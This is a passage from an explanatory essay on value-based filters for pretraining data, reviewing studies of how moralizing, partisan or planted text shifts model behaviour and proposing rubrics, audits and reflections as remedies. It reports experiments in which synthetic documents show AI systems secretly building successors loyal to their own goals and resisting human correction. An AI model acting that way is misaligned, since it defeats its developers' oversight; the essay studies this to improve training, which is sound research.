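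A genre can have a high ratio and still gain little text. If ethics essays made up 0.01% of a corpus, a ratio of 6 would raise their share by only 0.05 percentage points. Comment sections had a ratio of only 1.5 under DCLM-fasttext, but their share rose by about 4 points. Developers who want to set quotas for genres would need both the ratio and the change in share. Measuring these for rare genres takes large samples. A random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only about ten from a genre that makes up 1% of the corpus, and that count could easily be six or fourteen by chance.

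Some plain accounts of good conduct would remain. Obituaries, memoirs and profiles count as nonfiction writing in Wettig and colleagues' scheme, and both filters favored that format. But the format is meant for work by journalists and other professional writers, so a newspaper's obituary of a famous doctor who treated the poor for free would have a better chance of passing than a blog post by a woman whose neighbor drove her to chemotherapy.

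## What a model may learn from moralizing text

An unusual mix of genres does harm only if training on it changes how a model behaves. Testing this directly takes a lot of computing, since each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours to train. Most researchers therefore fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning shows what some kind of text can do when it is concentrated, whereas pretraining mixes the same text into a huge corpus.

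### Manner, position and knowledge of speakers

Imagine that a corpus contains thousands of posts like this invented one:

> Landlords who evict in winter are monsters. Anyone with a conscience must demand a ban.

A model trained on housing campaigners' writing against winter evictions might copy their manner, adopt their position, or only learn that campaigners write this way. If a landlord asks for help with a letter to a tenant three months behind on rent, a model that has copied the manner would scold the landlord. One that has adopted the position might politely advise against ever evicting anyone in winter. One that has only learned how campaigners write would help with the letter as before, and would also write a better speech for a tenants' rally if asked.

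| What the model learned | What would change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Scolding and demands, even on unrelated subjects | Its answers to neutral questions about evictions |
| Position | Its answers to neutral questions about evictions | Its tone |
| Knowledge of speakers | Its imitations of campaigners | Its answers when nobody asks for an imitation |

To separate manner from position, researchers could write four versions of the same text, preachy or plain and for or against the ban, and train a model on each. Let *s* measure how strongly a model's answers to neutral questions favor the ban. The preachy text has transmitted its position to the extent of

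*s*<sub>preachy, for</sub> − *s*<sub>preachy, against</sub>,

and the plain text to the extent of

*s*<sub>plain, for</sub> − *s*<sub>plain, against</sub>.

If the difference is larger for the preachy models, moral language makes a model learn a position more strongly, whatever the position is. If both differences are near zero but the preachy models scold more, they have learned only the preachy style.

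In practice the effects may overlap. Minder and colleagues define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring the persona helps a model predict the text, so pretraining encourages the model to learn about speakers. They also describe the view that later training builds the assistant out of fragments of many speakers' personas. If that is right, knowing how preachers talk may do some harm, because some of the fragments could come from preachers.

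Researchers can also check a model's internal activations with truth probes, which estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied them to models speaking as characters who reject the modern consensus, such as Aristotle on the Earth's orbit. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the models said but had little effect on the probes' results. Training that caused broad misbehavior changed both. So a model can argue for something without representing it as true, at least when the claim is factual. It is less clear whether truth probes would work on moral claims such as "eviction is cruel". An assistant that always plays a bigot is also no better for its users than one that has adopted a bigot's views.

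A model may also absorb claims from a source it can recognize as unreliable. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on documents about false facts. Some of the documents carried a clear notice that their content was false. The models could easily spot the notice when asked, but training on these documents still made them more likely to treat the false claims as true. Only an instruction that got the models to treat the material as role-play seemed to prevent this. If models learn values the way they learn facts, a news article that quotes a demagogue and then refutes him could still pass on some of what he said.

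### Adding good and bad examples of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* gives the best controlled evidence that pretraining text can change a model's behavior. It compares four models that differ only in their training text about AI. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents. One model got the ordinary text, and another got a version with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had synthetic documents added, amounting to about 1% of the tokens, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

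The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would generalize. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

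| Training text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

All four models went through the same assistant training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, when a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model with bad examples did better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

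Good examples therefore helped far more than bad examples hurt. If the same were true of values in general, a value filter might do more damage by leaving out plain accounts of decent behavior than by letting in polemics.

But this is an argument by analogy. The documents described AI systems, and the questions told the model that it was an AI assistant, so it had trained on stories about the character it was asked to play. A preacher tells human listeners how to live, and a model would have to apply that advice to itself. For each question the documents covered, about 2,800 of them all showed an AI making the same choice, which is more uniform than any genre on the web. The tests were also simple, and the researchers didn't repeat pretraining with different random seeds because of the cost.

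### Ten features of writing

Brazilek and Dunn tested moral language itself, in work for the organization Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, and the two passages in each pair differ in one of ten features. In one pair about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, the first passage states a moral duty to free trapped animals and calls neglect a form of cruelty, while the second refers to a protocol and the risk of contamination.

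They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the 100 passages that had a given feature and, separately, on the 100 that lacked it. Base models have had no assistant training that could confound the results. Using five random seeds for each condition produced 200 fine-tuned models.

The test had 50 questions, each with an answer that favored animal welfare, which Brazilek and Dunn labeled aligned, and one that acknowledged the animals' suffering but gave priority to something else. For an answer of *n* tokens, the average log-probability is

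ℓ = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*w*<sub>*t*</sub> | question, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

A model's preference score is ℓ for the aligned answer minus ℓ for the other answer, averaged over the questions. The table gives the score after training on passages with the feature minus the score after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) |
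|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present tense instead of distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
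| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A difference of 0.174 means that the aligned answer's probability per token, relative to the other answer's, was about 19% higher. Both models already preferred the aligned answer on 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, so the experiment measured changes to an existing preference. Llama's score rose from 0.774 to 0.891 after fine-tuning on passages with moral vocabulary and fell to about 0.717 after fine-tuning on passages without it. Most of the other passages lowered Llama's score whether or not they had the feature being tested, and the useful features only made the drop smaller.

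Concrete detail weakened the preference and moral vocabulary strengthened it, but the study has serious weaknesses, so this is only weak evidence against training on plain accounts of good conduct. Each training set was about 14,000 characters long, roughly the length of a magazine article. The effect of moral vocabulary on Mistral was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and would not be significant after correcting for the ten features tested.

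The aligned answers were also slightly more assertive, while the others tended to concede a point first. A model could therefore prefer the aligned answers because it had trained on assertive sentences, whatever they were about. The certainty passages give some reason to suspect this. They had the largest effect on Llama, even though the certainty in them can be about a fact with no moral content, as when one states that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" where a trapped animal is.

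The moral vocabulary passages have a different problem. A passage about a duty to prevent cruelty takes a position and a passage about a protocol does not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of moral words from the effect of taking a position. To explain the result, Brazilek and Dunn propose that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, and learns a scene from text that describes it.

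### The same method for a bad cause

If that explanation is correct, the advice to assert a position in moral terms would work for any position. An advocate for animals could write that neglecting a trapped dog is cruel, and a bigot could write, with the same certainty and the same density of moral words, that renting to foreigners is a betrayal of decent families. The experiment had no passages like the bigot's, so it doesn't show that moral language favors humane values. A value filter that selected both passages for their moral vocabulary would teach the model both views, though the developer wanted it to learn only the first.

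Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) give evidence in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that training can push a model left or right. They wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose, with no slurs or conspiracy theories, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set. The left-leaning answers moved the model left on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the right-leaning answers moved it right by a similar amount. The balanced answers also moved it slightly right, which shows how hard it is to write neutral training text.

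The slant doesn't have to be deliberate. Graham and colleagues also trained the model on 50 pieces of workplace advice that explained individual problems in structural terms, in the style of a human resources consultant. The advice moved the model's politics left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics did.

Some of the models also gave extreme answers. When asked open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave an extreme answer 28% of the time, while the original model never did. But on prompts that pushed for extreme views, the trained model became more extreme in both directions. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on hard-left ones. Adopting right-wing positions should not have raised its score on hard-left prompts, so it may also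 have learned a willingness to argue for whatever the user asked about.

The positions a model picks up from a text seem to be linked to how the text is written. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the usual tone of an AI assistant, keeping the content the same, the shifts were smaller. The academic prose may have led the model to infer a particular kind of author and fill in that author's other opinions. Or the assistant's tone may already have been familiar to the model, so training on it changed less.

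Their experiment on food safety separates manner from content better. One set of 100 answers was scientifically accurate, and another gave the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine, with contrasts such as pure and compromised. This is close to the purity language that some value filters would reward. The wellness version made the model more credulous about health, religion and even gardening. When users described dangerous delusions, the strength of its pushback fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A third set, with false content, reduced it much further, to 0.10. The credulity scores may partly measure tone, because the judge was also looking for wellness language, but tone is less likely to explain the loss of pushback. That loss suggests that copying a manner can change which claims a model endorses.

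*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports this effect in four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The effect hardly changed when the researchers removed test situations that resembled those in training. If this holds for online outrage, a comment that only says "Disgusting" under a photo of two men kissing could teach a model something about the commenter's beliefs without stating them.

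Training a model on a cultural preference does not always shift its politics in the expected direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one model to support coastal teams and another to support southern ones. The models did not move left and right, respectively, as predicted. They answered most political questions similarly, though both occasionally gave radical answers.

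### Encyclopedias, tweets and scripture

Text that doesn't preach can still shift a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that leans further right. Both sets covered the same 52,304 subjects. The models then debated simulated users, and the researchers counted how often the models accepted a user's argument.

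Qwen3-8B accepted the arguments of left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than those of right-leaning users after training on Wikipedia, but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Users' politics made much more difference than whether they appealed to emotion or to facts. The experiment tested articles written in an encyclopedic style, so it is better evidence about the selection of content than about moral language. The result is consistent with the finding that state media in training data can make a model's answers more favorable to a government.

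Training on social media can do broader damage. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four assistants on either short, popular tweets or long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers then gave all the models another round of assistant training. The popular tweets made the models worse at reasoning and more willing to follow harmful instructions. On a personality test scored from 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B scored 47 for narcissism after the popular tweets and 22 after the long ones.

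The model's psychopathy score was 2 before any of this training, 40 after training on the long tweets and 76 after training on the popular ones. So a large part of the increase after the popular tweets came from the training procedure or from tweets in general. The researchers chose tweets by popularity and length and did not measure moral language. Popular tweets may well contain more outrage, but they also contain jokes and advertisements. Training on clickbait, conspiracy theories and similar junk generally had smaller effects.

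Evidence on religious text is even thinner. Sencar and colleagues showed that answers written by Islamic scholars can change an assistant, but apparently no published experiment has trained a model on ordinary sermons and measured its general behavior. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites experiments that put scripture in the prompt instead. This raised larger models' scores on a test of virtue but did not help smaller ones. When models had room to deliberate, it also changed how they played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer.

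A prompt's effect is temporary, but it can hint at what training would do. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in a prompt and found that the original model shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned one, though usually not as far. A developer could try the same thing with a few sermons, editorials or campaign posts before adding thousands of them to a corpus. Finding no shift would not prove much, since fine-tuning sometimes shifted the model on subjects where the prompt had not.

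### Why the harm may be small

Violent manifestos are not much of a worry, because they are diluted in trillions of tokens of other text. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist speech in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Language models flagged candidates, a second model rechecked them, and an expert on extremism read 30 of those that remained. About half of the 30 contained extremist narratives or hate speech. The researchers estimated that at least 1 in 2,000 documents in the corpus contains such material.

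That could still mean hundreds of thousands of documents, but only a 0.05% share. The bad examples in *Alignment Pretraining* made up about 1% of the tokens, roughly twenty times as much, and had no measurable effect on the held-back questions. A value filter would have to oversample extremist text heavily to reach that level, and safety filters usually remove some of that text first.

Sermons and editorials are not nearly so rare. Religion and politics were both common topics in the web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted, although much of that text is neither preaching nor polemic. Even for rare text, it is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and *Alignment Pretraining* leaves this question to future work. A small share can be enough to have a lasting effect. Xing and colleagues cite research in which text that made up just 0.1% of the pretraining data lastingly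 changed models' behavior, although that text was planted for this purpose and ordinary sermons are not.

Dilution also depends on when the text appears in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, good examples added only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well, after assistant training, as examples spread throughout. A developer who saved the highest-scoring documents for the end, as many do with text they consider high quality, would give those documents influence far out of proportion to their share of the training data.

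Mixing in ordinary text reduces the shift. When Graham and colleagues trained on equal amounts of economics answers and general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only two of ten subjects. Their effects were also smaller in Gemma-3, an open model. Pretraining corpora contain a far higher proportion of unrelated text than an equal mix, so a value filter would probably cause much smaller shifts than fine-tuning did.

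Assistant training may remove some of what remains, as it did for the model trained on bad examples of AI, but it builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a model's activations that correspond to personas form early in pretraining. Researchers could still use directions from the base model to steer the finished assistant. Assistant training changed how the model expressed the personas but didn't erase them.

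Assistant training data can also be slanted. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the conversations used to train the Olmo 3 assistant had about six times as much left-leaning as right-leaning political content, compared with about twice as much in the pretraining corpora. The base model's political stance already correlated at 0.91 with that of its data, and assistant training raised the correlation only to 0.96. These correlations don't prove that the data caused the stance, but they give no sign that later training corrected for it.

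Finally, a model may need training on hateful rhetoric to recognize it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. With more 4chan text, the models became better at detecting toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text at first. Average toxicity rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 when 4chan made up a tenth of the data. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then reduced it to 27, compared with 39 for the model pretrained only on clean text. Beyond about a tenth, more 4chan text began to make the models harder to correct.

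The same may be true of propaganda. A model that has never seen a call to drive out the neighbors might not recognize a politely worded one, or be able to explain to a user what is wrong with it. But 4chan's abuse is easy to correct partly because developers can measure toxicity well and agree that they want less of it. They have no comparable measure for the harm in a polite sermon that tells parents to keep their children away from the family at the temple, and an assistant trained to be polite could still repeat that advice.

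## Rubrics and sampling rules that could correct the bias

A question like "does this text express good values?" lets a single overall impression determine the score. The simplest fix is to use several narrower questions. Developers could measure the harm in a polite sermon if one of those questions were directly about it.

### Splitting the score

Take the rubric line "expresses strong ethical values, 0 to 5". A developer could replace it with five separate ratings:

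- **Moral density:** the share of moral words, which a program counts and the developer records without giving credit for it.
- **Conduct depicted:** what the text presents as right or normal behavior, and how copying it would affect other people.
- **Treatment of opponents:** whether the writer blames people only for what they did.
- **Care with facts:** whether a reader could check the claims, and whether the writer admits to guessing.
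- **What the reader is urged to do:** the demand, and what would happen if many readers obeyed it.

The last four run from −2 to +2, or "none" if there is nothing to rate. Here are plausible scores for the post about people who "stole from the sick", the sermon telling children to be honest and merciful, and the account of the brother who returned $640:

| Rating | Outraged post | Sermon | Plain account |
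|---|---|---|---|
| Moral density | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Conduct depicted | None | None | +2 |
| Treatment of opponents | −2 | None | None |
| Care with facts | −2 | None | +1 |
| What the reader is urged to do | −1 | +2 | None |

The account shows good conduct without urging it, while the sermon only urges it. A developer who wants more examples of decent behavior can now select for them. Without the words "presents as right or normal", a history of a massacre would score −2 for conduct.

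Demands are easy to miss because they are often implicit, as 47% were in *The Moralization Corpus*. Annotators restated them in plain sentences, for example turning "Women still earn less than men" into "Women should be paid equally". An LLM judge could do the same before rating the demand, although it might also invent demands in neutral news reports.

The developer still has to turn the ratings into a decision, and averaging them would be a mistake. Suppose an article scores +2 for conduct, +1 for facts, +1 for courtesy to opponents, and −2 for urging parents to shun a family because of its religion. Its average of +0.5 would pass a cutoff of 0. A floor rule would reject any document with a rating of −1 or lower, whatever its average. A rating of "None" should not count as 0, or plain accounts would lose points for mentioning no opponents.

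A split rubric can still fail. If a judge gives all the ratings at once, one may influence another, much as the morality of an act changed some models' ratings of grammar. Separate prompts would reduce this but take more compute. The small classifier that scores the full corpus might also go back to predicting good conduct from moral words. The article about Nurse Lin would still pass, because its faults are omissions.

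Nobody appears to have tested such a rubric on web pages. Minder and colleagues used a four-part rubric with a floor rule on an easier task, which was to check short value reflections that a model had written for their training data. They revised the judge's prompt about 50 times. The judge's agreement with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though rerunning the same prompt could change the figure by 0.13. Web pages are longer and more varied, so a developer can expect at least as much work.

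### Subtracting the effect of vocabulary

A developer who already has a single score *S* for every document could adjust it instead of starting again. The adjustment subtracts the part of the score that moral density *D* predicts:

*S*′ = *S* − *bD*.

To find *b*, the developer fits a straight line to the scores and moral densities of a large sample and takes its slope. In this invented example, scores are out of 10, and the predicted score rises by 0.2 points for each percentage point of moral density.

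| Document | *S* | *D* | *bD* | *S*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics essay on lying to the dying | 7.5 | 15% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Tirade | 7.0 | 25% | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Plain account of a good act | 5.5 | 0% | 0 | 5.5 |
| Shop's returns policy | 5.0 | 1% | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The tirade drops from second place to last, as intended. But the essay also drops, from first to third, below the returns policy, because a long discussion of lying has to use the word "lie".

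The adjustment is too large because good documents may have more moral words for legitimate reasons. Suppose that *S* = *Q* + *cD*, where *Q* is the quality the developer wants and *c* is the undeserved bonus for moral words. If *Q* also tends to rise with *D*, at a rate *q*, the slope of the fitted line is

*b* = *c* + *q*,

and subtracting *bD* removes some of the quality along with the bonus. If *c* is 0.12 and *q* is 0.08, the essay should lose only 0.12 × 15 = 1.8 points. That would leave it with 5.7 and put it back in first place, while the tirade would still come last with 4.0.

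The developer can't tell from ordinary documents how much of *b* is *c*. To measure *c*, the developer would have to rewrite passages to include more moral words, keep everything else the same, and score both versions. If raising moral density by 20 percentage points raises the score by 2.4 points, *c* is 2.4/20, or 0.12.

Even with a perfect estimate of *c*, the adjustment would not correct for propaganda that uses few moral words. Its result would also depend on the word list. It is a standard statistical correction, but nobody appears to have tried it on a value filter.

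### Setting quotas for genres

With genre quotas, the developer decides how much text to take from each genre and then takes the highest-scoring documents in each until the quota is full, so the threshold differs by genre. In the earlier bell-curve example, keeping the top 10% of each group would require thresholds of 1.28 for ordinary documents and 2.28 for those dense in moral language, and both oversampling ratios would be 1.

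Quotas have better experimental support than the other changes to scoring or selection, though that support comes only from quality filters. Wettig and colleagues chose a mix of topics and formats and applied each quality filter separately within every category. Average benchmark scores rose from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM-fasttext. The developers of Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, already set a different quality threshold for each topic, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). Topic thresholds alone wouldn't protect the mix of genres, because sermons could still displace church histories within the topic of religion.

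Developers also have to choose the quotas. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on each of two benchmarks. The best mix for one had much more science, while the best for the other had more about homes, hobbies and fashion. Developers have no agreed benchmark for values, and different tests might favor equally different mixes. Keeping the original shares is simpler, but it preserves any imbalance in the crawl, such as missing text from independent broadcasters that block crawlers.

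The more basic problem is that a quota sets how many sermons get in but not which ones. If one preacher describes driving a neighbor to dialysis every Tuesday and another repeats "righteous" forty times, a filter that favors moral words will choose the second sermon. It will do the same with blogs and editorials, so the corpus could have the right mix of genres and still contain the most moralizing examples of each. Quotas therefore need to be combined with a better score.

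Myntti and colleagues found that a model trained on the whole unfiltered dataset did better on benchmarks than any model trained on a single genre, which is a reason to keep some text from every genre.

### Testing with matched pairs

Before using a filter, a developer can check whether it responds to words or to conduct. One set of pairs describes the same act with and without moral words:

> She saw that the bank had paid her twice, and she called to tell them.

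> An honest woman with a strong sense of duty, she saw that the bank had paid her twice, and she called to tell them.

Another set uses the same moral words for opposite ends:

> Decent people protect the weak. Stand at the gate tonight and let the families in.

> Decent people protect the weak. Stand at the gate tonight and keep the families out.

Let *W* be the average gain in score from adding moral words, and *E* the average difference in score between the good end and the bad one. A good filter has a *W* near 0 and a large *E*, while a filter that only counts moral words has a large *W* and an *E* of 0. If a filter had a *W* of 1.8 and an *E* of 0.6, calling somebody honest would raise the score three times as much as sheltering families instead of shutting them out.

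A few hundred pairs are enough for this test. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 225 pairs give a standard error of 1.5 / √225 = 0.1, so *W* can be estimated to within about 0.2 points.

Good pairs are hard to write, because adding moral words also makes a passage longer and can make its narrator sound smug. A third version with neutral additions of the same length ("a tall woman with a strong Welsh accent") would help separate these effects. *The Moralization Corpus* has no such controls. Its paired examples on child poverty differ in more than wording, since one attacks a mayor for ignoring the problem and the other describes research into it.

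Unintended clues can also make a test too easy. When Minder and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice test of moral decisions, some wrong answers contained phrases such as "without telling her" that gave them away. Removing these phrases increased the difficulty more than any other change, especially for smaller models. This suggests that small models rely more on obvious wording, so a developer should run the pairs through the final classifier as well as the LLM judge.

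A filter that judges two-sentence examples correctly may still misjudge a long page, so some of the pairs should appear inside ordinary articles. Apparently no one has tried this kind of test on a value filter.

### Auditing the selected text by genre

Matched pairs show what a filter responds to, but only an audit can show what it does to a real corpus. People label one random sample of documents from above the threshold and another from below it, without knowing which is which. If the filter keeps a share *k* of all documents, and a genre makes up a share *a* of those above the threshold and *u* of those below, its oversampling ratio is

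*R* = *a* / (*ka* + (1 − *k*)*u*).

Suppose the filter keeps 10% of documents, and people find 300 sermons in a sample of 10,000 documents above the threshold and 78 in a sample of 10,000 below it. Sermons made up about 1% of the original corpus (0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.78%) and make up 3% of the filtered one, so the ratio is about 3. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from roughly 2.5 to 3.6. With only 1,000 documents in each sample, it would run from about 1.7 to 5, which is too wide to tell a modest bias from a severe one.

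The precision of an estimate of a genre's share depends mostly on how many examples of the genre are in the sample. About 100 are enough to estimate the share to within 20% of its value. Finding that many takes about 10,000 documents if the genre makes up 1% of the sample and 100,000 if it makes up 0.1%. At a minute each, one person would need about 1,700 hours to label 100,000 documents. A model could search for likely examples first, but people would still have to check a random sample of the documents it didn't flag.

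Minder and colleagues' audit of their safety classifier shows why an audit needs samples from both above and below the threshold. They had Claude Opus 4.6 reassess 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most harmful category. Claude agreed with that rating for only 2.7% of them and rated 61% harmless or nearly so, including domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. But they checked only documents above their threshold for harm, so the audit can't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed. Similarly, an audit of only the documents that a value filter kept would not reveal the plain accounts of kindness it had discarded.

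An audit of a value filter should also record who wrote each page. Most of the websites that Lucy and colleagues studied belonged to organizations, while the plainest accounts of good conduct may come from individuals. Developers would have to repeat the audit whenever the filter changes. *What Are They Filtering Out?* reports that harm classifiers can target different kinds of harmful text, and that even switching between two lists of bad words changes which passages a filter flags.

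### Keeping the documents and adding reflections

A developer could also leave the documents in place and add comments on them. In the method of Minder and colleagues, called synthetic persona pretraining, a model reads part of a document and writes a short reflection in the first person. It follows a constitution, a list of 35 principles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. For the sermon that politely told parents to keep their children away from the family at the temple, a reflection might read:

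> The preacher asks for respect, but he wants children kept apart because of where a family worships. He doesn't mention anything the family has done wrong.

The developers insert the reflection at a random point in the document, after a special marker. The model trains on both texts but can't use the reflection to predict the rest of the document. It therefore still learns what preachers say, as well as how somebody with the chosen values would respond. Later training teaches the assistant to speak in the voice of the reflections.

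This method has been tested on a much larger scale than the other remedies. Minder and colleagues added reflections to 51.4 million documents and trained a model with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. On a test of whether models choose the action that fits the constitution, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for one trained without reflections and 25% for guessing. In moral dilemmas about AI, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often.

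The gain on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points for a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, so the method may work better at larger scales. The gain disappeared when the developers added the reflections only at the end of pretraining. It also depended on assistant training that matched the reflections. Before that training, the two models scored 52.1% and 49.3% on the constitution test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model trained with reflections did worse than the one without them in one important category, dilemmas in which an AI resists human attempts to correct it.

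Removing the documents rated harmful did not alone produce the gain on the dilemmas. This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because the audit suggests most of what the classifier removed was not very harmful.

Adding reflections doesn't change the mix of genres, so it avoids oversampling sermons but doesn't correct an imbalance already in the corpus. The reflections could also introduce preaching, although the model that wrote them was instructed to "avoid moralising tone", point out where values conflict, and distinguish depicting wrongdoing from endorsing it. That one model wrote all 51.4 million reflections, so any bias it had would be repeated throughout the corpus. Minder and colleagues did not test whether their model became less preachy or less partisan.

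Polite documents would also often get no reflection. The developers added reflections to every document rated harmful, but to only a random sample of the rest, about 6% of that text. A sermon that no safety classifier flagged would probably get none, and a reflection placed early in it could miss a condemnation near the end. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a related method that inserts a safety judgment after each stretch of text, which would help with long documents. A developer worried about moralizing could also choose documents for reflection by their moral density.

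Writing the reflections took about 13,000 processor-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the model. That ratio would fall for larger models, because the reflections can be reused while training takes more compute.

### The cost to protest writing

Rules against anger or preaching could remove some of the best moral writing. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester, New York, that their Fourth of July celebration was a sham. His speech is furious and full of moral words, so the vocabulary adjustment would cut its score heavily. It is also careful with facts. Douglass points out that Virginia had 72 crimes for which a Black man could be put to death, only two of which carried the same penalty for a white man. But a judge that mistook his condemnation of slaveholders for contempt might give him −2 for his treatment of opponents, and the floor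 rule would then reject the speech.

Two years earlier, the minister James Henley Thornwell had defended slavery in a Charleston sermon, *The Rights and the Duties of Masters*. The sermon is learned and mostly calm, although one passage groups abolitionists with atheists and communists. Thornwell urges slaveholders to treat the people they enslave justly, which a careless judge could score as good advice. A filter with a rule against anger would probably rank his sermon above Douglass's speech.

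With the split rubric, a judge can tell Douglass from Thornwell by asking what would happen if listeners obeyed each of them. Listeners who obeyed Douglass would end slavery, while those who obeyed Thornwell would continue it more gently. A judge today would find the choice easy, but one that had learned its morals from respectable opinion in Charleston in 1850 might well have favored Thornwell. No rubric can guarantee that today's judges aren't making a similar mistake about something else.

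Filters already have this problem on a smaller scale. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) notes that a widely used toxicity classifier labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who labeled its training data. If those people think anger is improper, the classifier will learn to penalize it, even in a victim's account of what happened.

A developer could check for this by running the filter on a reference set of abolitionist sermons, suffrage speeches and strike leaflets, along with calm defenses of what their writers opposed. If the defenses passed more often than the protests, the developer would know that the rubric was rewarding politeness. *Data Caricatures*, the study of African American Language, offers a model for this test, but no one seems to have built a comparable one for protest writing.

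Exempting protest writing from the rules wouldn't solve the problem, because people have also marched and petitioned to keep Black children out of white schools. Somebody would still have to decide which protest writing belongs in the corpus, and they should publish their reasons so others can object.
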